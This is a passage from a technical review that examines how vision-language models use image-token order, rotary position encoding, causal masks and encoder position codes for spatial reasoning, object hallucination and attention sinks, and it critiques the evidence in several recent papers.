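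The same paper contrasts these results with a patch shuffle, which cuts the picture into a grid, from 2×2 up to 14×14, and scrambles the pieces. LLaVA-OneVision was sensitive to the patch shuffle on MathVista and on AI2D, a test about diagrams. The contrast is weak, since the token shuffle also lowered its scores on these tests, by 8.3 and 5.7 points. Oddly, LLaVA-NeXT lost 10.3 points on MathVista from the token shuffle but very little from the patch shuffle. Part of the loss from a token shuffle may therefore come from giving the decoder a kind of sequence that was absent from its training.

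### Answers that change while the score does not

Average scores can also stay nearly the same while individual answers change. In *TIVS*, Qiao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) shuffled the image tokens of TinyLLaVA, which has a 1.1-billion-parameter decoder. They tested it on 192 questions from POPE, which asks whether an object is present in the picture. Over three shuffles, accuracy fell by an average of 0.17 percentage points, but 4.69% of the answers changed, about nine per shuffle. Nearly as many changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

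Replacing the tokens with random vectors of the same mean and spread lowered accuracy by 25 points, so the model was using what the tokens contained. The test used only 32 different images, and the 95% interval for the effect of shuffling runs from −3.5 to +3.3 points, so shuffling could still cause a loss as large as most of those in LLaVA-1.5. On 48 of the POPE questions, Qiao and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, whose accuracy did not change, and SmolVLM-256M, which gained two correct answers. A model can tell whether a picture contains a dog without knowing where the dog is, so POPE is a poor test of whether a model uses location.

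### The "bag of tokens" claim

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, chose benchmarks that include spatial questions. They shuffled the image tokens of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5:

| Test | Raster order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 78.2 | 77.4 |
| POPE | 87.3 | 87.1 |
| GQA | 61.4 | 58.6 |
| CV-Bench 2D | 56.6 | 56.3 |

They infer a strong "bag-of-tokens" tendency, by analogy with the "bag of words", which represents a text by its words but not their order. The largest loss is on GQA, which has many questions about relations between objects. CV-Bench 2D asks about counts and spatial relations, but nearly half of its questions have only two options, so a model that scores 56.6% there has little spatial skill to lose.

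In a second experiment, Qi and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 with fewer image tokens, averaging neighbouring ones after the projector to leave 256, 64, 16 or one. Even with a single image token, scores on GQA, POPE and CV-Bench 2D fell by at most 8.5%. A model with one image token has no token order to use, so these benchmarks can't show much about whether a model with 576 tokens uses their order. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks may not test detailed spatial reasoning.

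Their explanation for the indifference to order is the length of the vectors. Image tokens enter the decoder with lengths between about 10 and 1,000, while text tokens have lengths of at most about 1. The attention score can be written as

$$\frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt d} = \frac{\lVert q_i\rVert\,\lVert k_j\rVert\cos\phi}{\sqrt d}$$

where φ is the angle between query and key after RoPE has rotated them. Long image vectors would give image tokens extreme scores, so the decoder learns in training to turn those scores down. With little attention going to image tokens, their positions can hardly affect the output.

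This account leaves out that Vicuna rescales every token's vector to a standard length before computing queries and keys, so the length of an image token's vector does not directly affect its attention scores. Length could still matter because each layer adds its output to the token's vector, and an output of ordinary size barely changes the direction of a very long vector.

When Qi and colleagues retrained the model with image vectors scaled to the length of text vectors, its score on CV-Bench 2D rose from 56.6% to 59.9%. They also built a synthetic benchmark of coloured shapes, with questions that general knowledge can't answer, such as whether the circle is below the square. Rescaling raised accuracy on this benchmark from 56.6% to 59.3%. Adding features from the encoder's middle layers raised it to 64.8% by giving the decoder more of the location information that the encoder already had.

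The 2025 version of the paper did not report a token shuffle on the synthetic benchmark. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later conference version did, and that it found a sharp drop in performance. LLaVA-1.5 evidently uses the order of its image tokens when a question depends on location and offers no shortcut.

### How the encoder writes location into a token

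Encoders store location in different ways. SigLIP and similar encoders add a position embedding to each patch at the input. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) points out that even a blank image therefore produces a different token at every location. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder has only rotary codes, which change how strongly patches attend to each other but add nothing to the patches themselves, so a uniform image gives identical tokens everywhere. In an ordinary picture, the patches differ, and each patch's vector comes to reflect its location through the mixture of other patches it attends to.

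Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do MLLMs Struggle with Spatial Understanding?*, scrambled the position codes inside the encoder and left the pixels in place. On What'sUp, a set of photographs with objects to the left of, to the right of, on or under other objects, Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 86.7% to 9.0% and LLaVA-OneVision-7B from 98.7% to 12.3%. On questions about the attributes of objects, Qwen lost only 4.9 points and LLaVA-OneVision gained 1.5. Scrambling position numbers in the decoder did much less harm on What'sUp, costing 5.5 points and 1.0 point. (The paper is inconsistent about whether those decoder tests altered image or text tokens, so the encoder results are the safer evidence.)

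A benchmark made up mostly of attribute questions would have shown almost no effect in either case. The result also explains how shuffling the tokens can leave spatial answers intact. The encoder writes each token's location into the token itself, so the location moves with it.

### Swapping objects with and without their background

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, put the two sources of location in conflict. Their images contain three coloured squares in a line, and the model has to name the colour of the square on one side of the middle one. Suppose one image has red on the left and blue on the right, and a second image has them the other way round. The researchers replaced the left tokens of the first image with the right tokens of the second, and the right tokens of the first with the left tokens of the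 second.

After this swap, red tokens still occupy the left-hand places in the decoder's sequence, but they come from a picture in which red was on the right. A decoder that uses token order to determine location would still label the left square red, while one that uses the locations the encoder recorded would label it blue.

Swapping only the tokens that covered the squares did not reliably change Qwen2-VL-7B's answer. When the swap also included the strips of background in line with the squares, the answer switched to blue. This happened whether the experimenters replaced the tokens at the decoder's input or their states in any layer up to about the 24th. The encoder had apparently recorded the layout in the background tokens as well as in those of the objects. Consistent with this, linear probes trained on the squares' tokens to distinguish left, middle and right assigned matching labels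 to the plain background above and below each square.

The strip swap replaces far more of the image than the square swap. Qwen's grid has 12 × 12 tokens. Each square covers four tokens, while each strip is four tokens wide. If the strips run the full height of the grid, swapping them changes 96 of the 144 tokens instead of eight. But disrupting more of the image would, by itself, more likely make the model answer red or blue at random than switch its answer consistently.

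Cui, Prakash and colleagues then removed the encoder's record of the layout. They took each square's tokens from an image in which it stood alone in the middle, and the background tokens from an empty image. Accuracy on coloured squares fell from 100% to 60% in Qwen2-VL-7B and from 98% to 57% in Gemma-3-4B, still above the 33% expected from guessing. The vectors no longer showed where each square was, so the remaining above-chance accuracy must have come from the tokens' positions in the decoder's sequence. In this condition, swapping only the squares' tokens in Qwen's middle layers did change the answer. The decoder can work out the order itself, but it normally relies on the encoder.

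Pixtral-12B behaved differently. A strip swap changed its answers only in layers 8 to 17, the same layers in which its decoder built a layout without help from the encoder. It therefore seems to depend mainly on the decoder. It was also the weakest of the five models, scoring 55% on coloured squares before any intervention.

The encoder's location information also matters in photographs. Cui, Prakash and colleagues strengthened it by adding the probes' directions to every image token in photographs where the model had given a wrong answer about left and right or above and below. With the strength chosen on separate examples, this corrected 18 of 52 failures in Qwen2-VL-2B and 15 of 62 in Gemma-3-4B. Random directions corrected 9 and 7, respectively.

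### Mirroring newer models one part at a time

In M-RoPE models, image tokens can move to new places in the sequence and keep their height and width position IDs. The attention score between any two tokens then stays the same, and only the set of patches each token can attend to changes. This separates the effect of the causal mask from that of position encoding, which shuffling tokens in LLaVA-1.5 can't do.

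Cui, Yang and colleagues ran this test on Qwen2.5-VL with two-option questions from CV-Bench. They reordered the tokens in three ways and counted how many answers changed, in percent:

| New token order | Left–right, 3B | Left–right, 7B | Up–down, 3B | Up–down, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columns mirrored | 2.3 | 2.9 | – | – |
| Rows mirrored | 3.7 | 4.4 | 16.9 | 18.7 |
| Column by column instead of row by row | 3.1 | 3.9 | 7.9 | 15.4 |

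Mirroring the columns is a mild change because, in a 24 × 24 grid, it alters the number of patches any patch can attend to by at most 23, compared with up to 552 for mirroring the rows. But left–right answers also stayed the same under the larger changes, so they depend very little on which patches can attend to which. Mirroring the columns affected Qwen3-VL-4B even less, changing 0.3% of the left–right answers it had given correctly for both the normal and the flipped picture.

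Answers about up and down were less stable. Among questions that Qwen2.5-VL had answered correctly for both the original and a vertically flipped picture, mirroring the rows changed 24% of the 3-billion-parameter model's answers and 21% of the larger one's. Other rearrangements of the rows changed 11 to 16%. Much of the effect therefore comes from changing the order in any way, and the results don't establish that the decoder uses the order to tell up from down. But they show that which patches are visible can affect spatial answers even when a two-way encoder has processed the whole image. Cui, Prakash and colleagues found a related asymmetry in Gemma-3-4B, where swapping encoder vectors did not change answers about squares in a vertical line.

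The encoder's position codes had a far greater effect on answers about left and right. Cui, Yang and colleagues mirrored only the encoder's width codes and left every pixel in place. On left–right questions, the models then gave the same answer as when the picture itself was flipped in 93% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 90% for Qwen3-VL-4B and 84% for InternVL3-2B. Without the change to the codes, the answers matched in only 6 to 20% of cases.

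Some of these changes come from the general disruption of shuffling the codes. Random reorderings that kept the two objects in their original left–right order still changed 17 to 44% of answers, depending on the model. Reorderings that reversed the objects raised that share by 19 to 31 percentage points. On What'sUp, which has four answer options, mirroring the codes switched 72 to 95% of left–right answers to the opposite side and most of the rest to "on" or "under".

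Mirroring the decoder's width position numbers had almost no effect, but this test shows very little in Qwen2.5-VL because its M-RoPE assigns width to the slowest rotations. Even in an image 36 tokens wide, mirroring changes no angle by more than 0.0062 radians. In InternVL3-2B, which uses one-axis RoPE, mirroring changes the angles by 0.32 radians on average, but still only 2.5% of left–right answers changed.

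Cui, Yang and colleagues removed the width codes from the encoder and found that left–right accuracy was between 48% and 50%, about chance. On the few questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-2B still answered consistently, mirroring both the order and the numbers in the decoder changed about 30% of the answers. The samples are small (47 and 44 questions), but the results fit the idea that the decoder is a weak backup.

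Reading also depends on the encoder's codes. Under the width mirror, Qwen2.5-VL never read a printed word correctly, and about a third of its attempts began with the word's letters in reverse. A token shuffle leaves these codes intact, so it can't show how much location matters for reading.

### Tiles and video frames

When an encoder processes a picture in tiles, its position codes show where a patch lies in its tile but not where the tile belongs in the picture, so the encoder can't record the patch's location in the whole picture. Cui, Yang and colleagues gave InternVL3-2B pictures split into two side-by-side tiles, without the usual small overview image. Left–right accuracy fell from 73.1% to 66.7%, and swapping the two tiles lowered it further. With the overview and the usual tiling, mirroring the order changed only 2.8% of the answers that had been correct in both orientations.

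Part of LLaVA-NeXT's loss on charts may come from mixing tokens across tiles. If the shuffle did this, the decoder lost the information about which tile each token came from. The overview would help with large objects, but small labels on a chart may be legible only in the tiles.

The same problem applies to the order of video frames. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) describes an experiment that kept the pixels correct but shuffled the decoder's positions. The accuracy of a probe that normally identified a frame's place in the video fell to chance in Molmo models and to 61–63% in Qwen models. Position codes within a single frame cannot indicate whether that frame came first or last.

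### A new order in every layer

*Random Wins All* (2026) describes versions of LLaVA that reshuffle the image tokens at every decoder layer, during both training and testing. Each token's position code moves with it. Scores improved on all the reported benchmarks, including GQA, POPE and TextVQA.

At first sight this supports the bag-of-tokens claim, but the constant reshuffling also removes most of the causal mask's restriction. With a fresh order in each layer, any patch has an even chance of seeing any other, so the probability that it has seen a given patch directly at least once after L layers is

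$$1 - 2^{-L}$$

which exceeds 99.9% after ten layers. The improvement could come from this wider view or from the variety that random orders add to training. Training a model with one random order per image, kept the same through all layers, would separate the two.

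## Moving an object around the image

The reverse of a token shuffle is to keep the token order fixed and move an object within the picture. If a model recognizes the object at the bottom of an image but misses it at the top, it has a spatial bias, as one would expect from a decoder that treats early and late patches differently. Two research groups tested for this bias by placing the same content in different parts of an image. One attributed it to position encoding. The other did too at first, but later used the same test to attribute it to the causal mask.

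### An object at 144 positions

In October 2024, Xing and colleagues looked for a cause of object hallucination, in which a model describes objects that aren't in the picture. They cut 3,000 objects out of photographs and pasted each one onto a plain grey image at every position of a 12 × 12 grid. Each time, they asked the model whether the object was in the image, so the right answer was always yes.

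They trained two models for this test, using the LLaVA-1.5 recipe with a shortened second stage. One received the image tokens in raster order and the other in reverse, from the bottom right to the top left. The raster model did worst at the top left, with 1,013 correct answers out of 3,000. The reverse model did worst at the bottom right, with 1,091. These are the counts down the left and right edges of the grid:

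| Grid row | Left edge, raster | Left edge, reverse | Right edge, raster | Right edge, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (top) | 1,013 | 1,226 | 1,153 | 1,283 |
| 2 | 1,202 | 1,363 | 1,226 | 1,331 |
| 3 | 1,360 | 1,425 | 1,354 | 1,355 |
| 4 | 1,357 | 1,345 | 1,447 | 1,399 |
| 5 | 1,485 | 1,426 | 1,366 | 1,315 |
| 6 | 1,425 | 1,379 | 1,321 | 1,283 |
| 7 | 1,336 | 1,342 | 1,270 | 1,272 |
| 8 | 1,312 | 1,224 | 1,351 | 1,223 |
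| 9 | 1,500 | 1,364 | 1,469 | 1,294 |
| 10 | 1,504 | 1,366 | 1,407 | 1,240 |
| 11 | 1,426 | 1,294 | 1,388 | 1,238 |
| 12 (bottom) | 1,196 | 1,135 | 1,154 | 1,091 |

Neither model's score rises steadily as the object moves towards the end of the sequence. In the raster model, the bottom-right corner is closest to the question and can attend to the whole image, yet it scores only 141 more than the top-left corner. Both models score poorly on the bottom row, and lower on the top row than on the rows just below it.

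The encoder might explain the weak edges. Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* that CLIP often misses objects away from the centre. A large CLIP model recognized both objects in 94.2% of What'sUp photographs when the main object was near the centre, and in 76.7% when it was not. But they traced the loss to the class token, which summarizes the image, and found that the patch vectors still captured the off-centre objects. LLaVA uses the patch vectors, so it doesn't necessarily have this weakness. A simpler possibility is that crops larger than a grid cell extended past the border.

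Comparing the two models at the same position largely cancels out whatever causes the weak edges. The reverse model does better in the top three rows, the two are close in the middle, and the raster model does better from row 8 down. With 3,000 objects, a single count has a standard error of about 27, so gaps of 100 to 200 are well beyond sampling noise. Each model was trained only once, but variation between runs would more likely raise or lower a model's counts across the whole grid than favor one model at the top and the other at the bottom. The order of the image tokens evidently affects which objects LLaVA misses.

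### Distance and visibility change together

Xing and colleagues attribute the pattern to RoPE's effect over long distances, which would make question tokens attend too little to the top-left patch in raster order, both in training and at inference.

The experiment can't establish this, because the bottom-right patch in the reverse model is both the farthest from the question and the only one that can't attend to any other patch. Its lack of context could therefore produce the same reversal.

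Two details make starvation the less likely explanation. The rest of each test image is blank, so a patch of the pasted object misses little by not attending to later patches, apart from those of the object itself. The effect also extends further into the sequence than starvation should, since Wu and colleagues found that starvation had faded after about 50 patches. The reverse model still gets 136 and 175 fewer answers right at the edges of row 9, which covers patches 145 to 192 in its sequence. But the mask could also have acted through training. If early patches carried less context in the training photographs, the decoder may have learned to rely on them less, even when a test image contains no context.

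Xing and colleagues also measured attention from question tokens to each image token in the first decoder layer of LLaVA-1.5. With RoPE, attention faded from the bottom right of the image to the top left. Without RoPE, this gradient disappeared. The causal mask can't have weakened the image tokens in this test, because the first layer receives them straight from the projector. This is good evidence that RoPE affects attention in the first layer, but it doesn't show that the gradient continues through the other 31 layers or causes the missed objects.

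### When RoPE scores fall with distance

The idea that RoPE weakens distant connections goes back to Su and colleagues, who derived an upper limit on the size of an attention score. *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026), which proposes a different position encoding for vision-language models, gives it as

$$\left|q^\top R_m\,k\right| \le C\,\big(|S_1| + |S_2| + \dots + |S_{d/2}|\big), \qquad S_j = e^{\mathrm{i}m\theta_1} + \dots + e^{\mathrm{i}m\theta_j}$$

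where m is the distance between the two tokens and C depends on the query and key. Each term in S_j is an arrow of length one that turns as the distance grows. At distance zero all the arrows point the same way and the sum is large. At longer distances they point in different directions and partly cancel.

*Beyond Sequential Distance* concludes that RoPE must suppress attention to the image, and more so as an answer gets longer and each new word lies farther from the patches. But a score doesn't have to fall when its upper limit does. The limit also applies to the score's absolute value, so if a strongly negative score shrinks towards zero, the distant token receives more attention.

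Scores do tend to fall when the query and key already match. If every entry of both vectors is 1, the score is proportional to

$$B_m = \sum_{i=0}^{d/2-1}\cos(m\theta_i)$$

at distance m. Vicuna has 64 pairs of dimensions in each attention head, so B is 64 at distance 0. It is about 62 at distance 1, 38 at distance 24 (the patch directly above) and 15 at distance 576. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) shows that the same sum measures how strongly a query prefers a key similar to itself over a random one. A question token looking for a matching patch would, on this account, find it harder to pick out at the top left.

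Other queries and keys behave differently. In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) prove that if the entries of both vectors are drawn at random from a normal distribution, the expected score is zero at every distance. They also prove that for any query and any distance, some key makes attention peak at exactly that distance. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) notes that each pair of coordinates contributes a wave that rises and falls with distance, so we can't assume a steady decline for a given query and key.

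A trained model's behaviour depends on which pairs it uses. Barbero and colleagues found that Gemma 7B, a text model, relies mostly on the pairs that rotate slowly. In Vicuna, the slowest pair turns by less than 4 degrees over 576 positions, so a patch's position in the image would have little effect on a head that relied on such pairs. Barbero and colleagues didn't study Vicuna, but the first-layer result suggests that its heads in that layer favour nearby tokens on average.

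The effect of an object's position also depends on the model's depth. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), a theoretical study, finds that RoPE's decay is small within a layer and that the causal mask counteracts it over many layers. Later tokens repeatedly take in information from earlier ones, so the earliest tokens gain influence. The mask may therefore harm early patches by denying them context, but also favour them by giving them more ways to influence the answer.

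### Counting from the edge to the centre

Xing and colleagues' remedy, concentric causal attention, renumbers the patches in square rings. All patches in the outermost ring get the first position, those in the next ring get the second, and so on to the four patches in the centre. LLaVA's 24 × 24 grid has 12 rings, so the farthest patch is 12 positions from the first question token instead of 576. The patch in row 10 and column 12, number 252 in raster order, is in the eleventh ring.

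The mask lets each patch attend to its own ring and to all rings outside it. Each patch in the outermost ring can therefore attend to the 92 patches in that ring, and the central four can attend to all 576. The average number of patches that a patch can attend to rises from 288.5 to 320. The method thus simultaneously shortens distances, gives the earliest patches more context and makes the centre the best-placed part of the image.

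*MCA-LLaVA* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead numbers each patch by its Manhattan distance to the nearest corner, which is the total number of horizontal and vertical steps between them. Corners have position 0, the central patches have position 22, and the patch in row 10 and column 12 has position 21. The causal mask again follows these positions from low to high.

Their comparison of several orders, all in LLaVA-1.5, is more informative than the headline result. CHAIR, the test in the last column, counts the captions that mention at least one object missing from the picture:

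| Order of positions | Distinct positions | POPE accuracy (%) | Captions with a hallucinated object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raster | 576 | 79.8 | 47.0 |
| Reverse raster | 576 | 76.6 | 48.1 |
| Concentric | 12 | 86.5 | 43.0 |
| Manhattan, corners to centre | 23 | 86.5 | 38.0 |
| Manhattan, centre to corners | 23 | 81.2 | 50.8 |

The last two rows of the table use the same number of positions, so they bring the image equally close to the question. They differ in whether the centre or the corners come last, and putting the centre last scores 5.3 points higher on POPE. Putting the corners last gains only 1.4 points over raster order, even though it also shortens the distances. If RoPE's decay over long distances were the main problem, both versions should have solved it.

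The gap more likely arises because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. An order that ends in the centre puts the subject's patches closest to the question and also lets them attend to the most of the image. This comparison can't separate the effects of these two advantages either.

### How much the new orders improve LLaVA

On POPE questions about photographs from the COCO dataset, Xing and colleagues report an average accuracy of 86.9% for the concentric model and 81.4% for ordinary LLaVA-1.5. They took the second figure from another paper. Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Attention Calibration*, compared the two again with a stronger baseline:

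| Absent objects in POPE | LLaVA-1.5 | Concentric |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 89.41 | 89.77 |
| Popular | 85.33 | 86.45 |
| Adversarial | 78.92 | 83.97 |

The average gain here is 2.2 points instead of 5.5. The three versions of POPE differ only in their choice of absent objects. In the adversarial version, these are things that often appear alongside what is in the picture, such as a fork next to a plate. Nearly all the gain comes from this version, so the concentric model mainly makes fewer false claims about absent objects. The pasting experiment tested the opposite error, overlooking objects that were there, so its maps don't explain this improvement.

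The improvement in captions is less certain. The share of long captions with a hallucinated object fell from 46.2% to 43.0%, a difference of 16 captions out of 500. The concentric model also scored higher on most general tests, including 57.6 against 50.0 on VizWiz. But the comparison scores again came from other papers. Wu and colleagues' ordinary causal model, trained with the same recipe as the concentric model, scored 56.0 on VizWiz and beat the concentric model on MMBench, 66.4 to 65.4.

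Zhu, Tao and colleagues question the explanation. They gave three models a blank white image and measured where they attended. In LLaVA-1.5, attention increased along the raster order, as Xing and colleagues had found, but mPLUG-Owl2 and LLaVA-NeXT attended strongly to seemingly arbitrary places. A fixed new order designed for LLaVA-1.5 may therefore not suit other models. However, CLIP's position embeddings still make a blank image's tokens differ, so this test doesn't isolate the decoder's effect.

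Their simplest remedy changes neither the order nor the mask. It divides the average attention on the blank image by the attention at each position, and multiplies the attention on real images by the result:

$$W = \frac{\mathrm{avg}(A_{\text{blank}})}{A_{\text{blank}}}, \qquad A' = W \odot A$$

Without any training, this raised LLaVA-1.5's average F1 score (which balances missed objects against false claims) on POPE from 85.3 to 87.2. The concentric model, which needs full retraining, scored 86.3. So a gain of this size on POPE is possible without letting any patch attend to more of the image. *Cross-Modal Attention Calibration for LVLM Hallucination Mitigation*, a later paper whose method also needs no training, still lists position bias among the causes of hallucination.

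### One picture in nine cells

Objects on a grey background are unlike anything in a model's usual input. Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Bias to Balance*, used whole pictures instead. They took 10,000 images with captions from LAION, a dataset collected from the web, and combined each with eight unrelated images in a 3 × 3 grid. They then moved the matching picture through all nine cells, which gave 90,000 composites, and asked whether any picture in the grid matched the caption. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, from left to right within each row of cells:

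| Model | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 75.7, 77.8, 71.7 | 71.0, 65.9, 68.4 | 65.9, 72.4, 68.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 68.9, 77.6, 70.9 | 58.5, 69.8, 62.5 | 55.2, 63.9, 57.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 83.8, 83.1, 78.1 | 85.1, 84.4, 79.0 | 84.4, 82.9, 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.9, 80.0, 81.7 | 83.8, 81.7, 83.6 | 84.2, 82.6, 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 82.3, 81.8, 82.6 | 82.4, 81.5, 81.7 | 82.5, 81.9, 81.0 |

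LLaVA-1.6 ranges from 65.87% to 77.75%, and LLaVA-NeXT from 55.20% to 77.62%. Both names refer to the same design, but the model listed as LLaVA-1.6 uses Mistral-7B as its decoder and the one listed as LLaVA-NeXT uses Llama 3. With 10,000 questions per cell, the standard error is at most half a point, which is too small to explain these differences. The larger Qwen model varies by only 1.6 points.

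Patches in the top row come early in raster order, so RoPE's decay and context starvation should hurt them most. But both LLaVA models do best there, while Xing and colleagues' raster model did worst. The extra influence a causal mask gives to early tokens would fit the LLaVA result better, although nobody tested that here.

Gemma 3, by contrast, is 5 to 6 points less accurate in the right column than in the other two, while its accuracy differs by about 1 point across the three rows. Its decoder lets image tokens attend to each other in both directions, so the drop can't come from a causal mask hiding context from the patches on the right, and spatial bias evidently has other causes as well.

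The LLaVA models also cut large images into tiles. If a model cuts a composite into four, the picture in the central cell is split among all four tiles, while a picture in a corner cell lies within one. Every region appears twice in the sequence, once in the small overview and once in the tiles. A cell's place in the grid therefore does not reliably indicate how far its tokens are from the question or how many tokens they can attend to.

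Every composite contains the matching picture, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%. The cells measure how often a model answers "yes" when it should, but not whether it would also answer "yes" to a grid without a match. Such biases can be strong. Cui, Yang and colleagues found that 64% of their models' errors on CV-Bench matched the models' answers to a blank image.

### Ruling out the vision encoder

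Zhu, Bai and colleagues looked for the cause by elimination, starting with the encoder. They divided composites into 400 regions, whited out one region at a time and measured how much the model's score for its answer changed. They used 20 matching pictures for each of the nine cells. In Gemma 3 and LLaVA-NeXT, whiting out regions of the matching picture changed the score most, wherever the picture was. They conclude that the encoder captures the picture equally well in every cell.

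The test doesn't isolate the encoder, because the answer comes from the whole model. If covering the matching picture changes the answer in every cell, then information from every cell passes through both the encoder and the decoder. If this result showed that the encoder was free of bias, it would show the same for the decoder.

A second test placed each of 1,000 pictures alone on a white background, in each of the nine cells, and computed the cosine similarity between the encoder's image tokens and the vectors of the caption's words. The similarity hardly changed with position. This test bypasses the decoder's layers, but it leaves out the eight other pictures that make the original task hard. Similarity to word vectors is also a doubtful measure of what an image token contains, because *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* found that the words closest to such tokens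 were mostly unrelated.

Even if both tests had ruled out the encoder, other possible causes would remain, including RoPE, the causal mask, the tiling of large images and the training data. For example, a decoder trained mostly on photographs with a central subject could come to rely on some regions more than others.

### The same position for every patch

In the first version of the paper, from September 2025, Zhu, Bai and colleagues blamed RoPE for treating image patches unequally. They didn't blame its decay with distance, because accuracy didn't follow distance. Their remedy, balanced position assignment, gives every image token the same position number, so that all patches are the same distance from any given word.

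This is close to the experiment that reversing the order couldn't provide. It removes the differences in distance and leaves the causal mask in place. Without any retraining, it changed the results as follows:

| Model | Average before | Average after | Range before | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 65.0 | 96.4 | 55.2–77.6 | 96.1–96.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 82.0 | 92.1 | 77.6–85.1 | 90.0–93.1 |
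| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.5 | 81.3 | 80.0–84.2 | 78.7–83.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 82.0 | 82.5 | 81.0–82.6 | 81.5–84.2 |

In LLaVA-NeXT, a bias of 22 points shrank to half a point while the mask stayed the same. This would be strong evidence that the bias comes from position encoding rather than the mask, except that "yes" was always the correct answer. The rise from 65% to 96% in an untrained condition may only mean that the new positions made the model say "yes" to almost everything, which would also remove any difference between cells. Adding composites without a match would show whether this happened.

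Scores did not rise as sharply on tests that included wrong options to choose from. After brief fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, Gemma 3's score on HallusionBench, a test of misleading images, fell from 63.9% to 60.2%, while LLaVA-1.6's rose from 53.6% to 54.9%. Qwen2.5-VL gained 10 points on ScienceQA and lost 1.6 on HallusionBench.

### Adding a summary of the whole image

By the February 2026 revision, Zhu, Bai and colleagues had changed their explanation of the bias to the causal mask. One of their arguments against RoPE came from testing Qwen2.5-VL at several resolutions. Higher resolution means more image tokens and longer distances, but the pattern of bias stayed much the same, and performance in some cells far from the question was worse at low resolution. This is evidence against a simple decay with distance, but it is weaker evidence about LLaVA, because Qwen2.5-VL uses M-RoPE, in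 which distance doesn't grow in proportion to the number of tokens.

Their new remedy, global context injection, leaves the mask alone and supplies the missing context beforehand. It computes a summary g from all the image tokens and mixes it into each token v_i:

$$v_i' = \phi_i(v_i,\, g)$$

The function φ_i includes a weight for each token and keeps the token's original content recoverable. Even the first image token then enters the decoder with some information about the last image token.

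An appendix gives a proof that this can't reduce the information available for the answer. It compares a token alone with the altered token plus the summary, and adding a variable never lowers the information in a set. The proof doesn't show that the decoder uses the summary or that the bias will shrink. The decoder already receives every token that goes into the summary.

Context injection raised accuracy wherever the matching picture was placed. If it worked by giving early patches the context they lack, it should have helped the earliest patches most and the last ones hardly at all, since the last ones can already attend to nearly everything. The gain at every position suggests that it does something else, either instead or as well. It's also unclear why the injected summary should help with this task, since most of it comes from eight unrelated pictures.

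Fine-tuning could account for some of the gain. Zhu, Bai and colleagues tuned the models with the new component on 10,000 examples but didn't tune the originals the same way for comparison. Their results also contain an error, since they give Qwen3-VL's average with the fix as 87.44% but its nine cells average 78.4%.

POPE is a fairer test of the fix because it includes questions about absent objects, so answering "yes" more often doesn't by itself raise accuracy. Average accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 0.4 points in Gemma 3n, LLaVA-1.6, InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and by 2.5 points in Qwen3-VL-8B. LLaVA-1.5 appears to gain 5.6 points, but this is measured from the same borrowed baseline of 81.4% that Xing and colleagues used. Its score of 87.0% is almost identical to the concentric model's 86.9%, although the two methods are based on different explanations of the problem.

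## Patches that draw attention whatever the question

Some image patches, called visual sinks, receive a lot of attention even when they have nothing to do with the question. LLaVA-1.5, for example, attends strongly to the same few unrelated patches whether it is processing the word "knife" or the word "cup". Researchers often attribute sinks in language models to the causal mask, but vision encoders also produce sinks and have no causal mask. A visual sink in the decoder could therefore originate in either the decoder or the vision encoder.

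### Sinks in language models

Softmax makes each token's attention weights sum to one, even when no earlier token is relevant. In most language models, the surplus attention goes to the first token. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token receives the most attention in 98% of attention heads (the parallel attention computations within a layer).

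This is harmless if the first token's value vector is small. Suppose token i gives it a weight of 0.95. The output is then

$$o_i = 0.95\,v_1 + \sum_{j>1} a_{ij}\,v_j$$

where the remaining weights add up to 0.05. If v_1 is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the token's state. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that sinks do behave like this, storing extra attention without contributing to the values. The type of position encoding made no difference to whether sinks emerged. They did not emerge when the experimenters relaxed the dependence between attention scores that softmax creates.

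The causal mask helps explain why the first token takes this role. It makes the first token visible to every other token and prevents any of them from influencing it, so the first token's key is the same for every text. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) lists causal masking among the causes that earlier studies proposed. But sinks can form without it, as in GenLIP and in BERT, an older text model with two-way attention. BERT's sinks are on the special tokens that mark the start of a text and the boundaries within it.

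### High-norm patches in vision encoders

In a vision encoder, a few patch vectors have a much larger norm (length) than the rest. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2024), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues found that these vectors lie on uninformative background but hold information about the whole image. Li, Hu and colleagues measured them in *SinkPruner* (2026) while developing a way to discard image tokens. Most norms were below 60, but about 1% of patches, or roughly six in a 24 × 24 grid, had norms between 60 and 250. Before the first attention layer, these patches closely resembled their four neighbours, as patches of sky or wall do.

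The usual explanation is that the encoder overwrites such a patch with a summary of the scene, which two-way attention makes available to every other patch. Little is lost because the patch's neighbours hold nearly the same content. Darcet and colleagues added register tokens to store this information separately, which cleaned up the patch vectors and improved results on tasks such as segmentation. However, *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* notes that registers can become sinks themselves. LLaVA-1.5's encoder has no registers, so its high-norm patches go on to the decoder.

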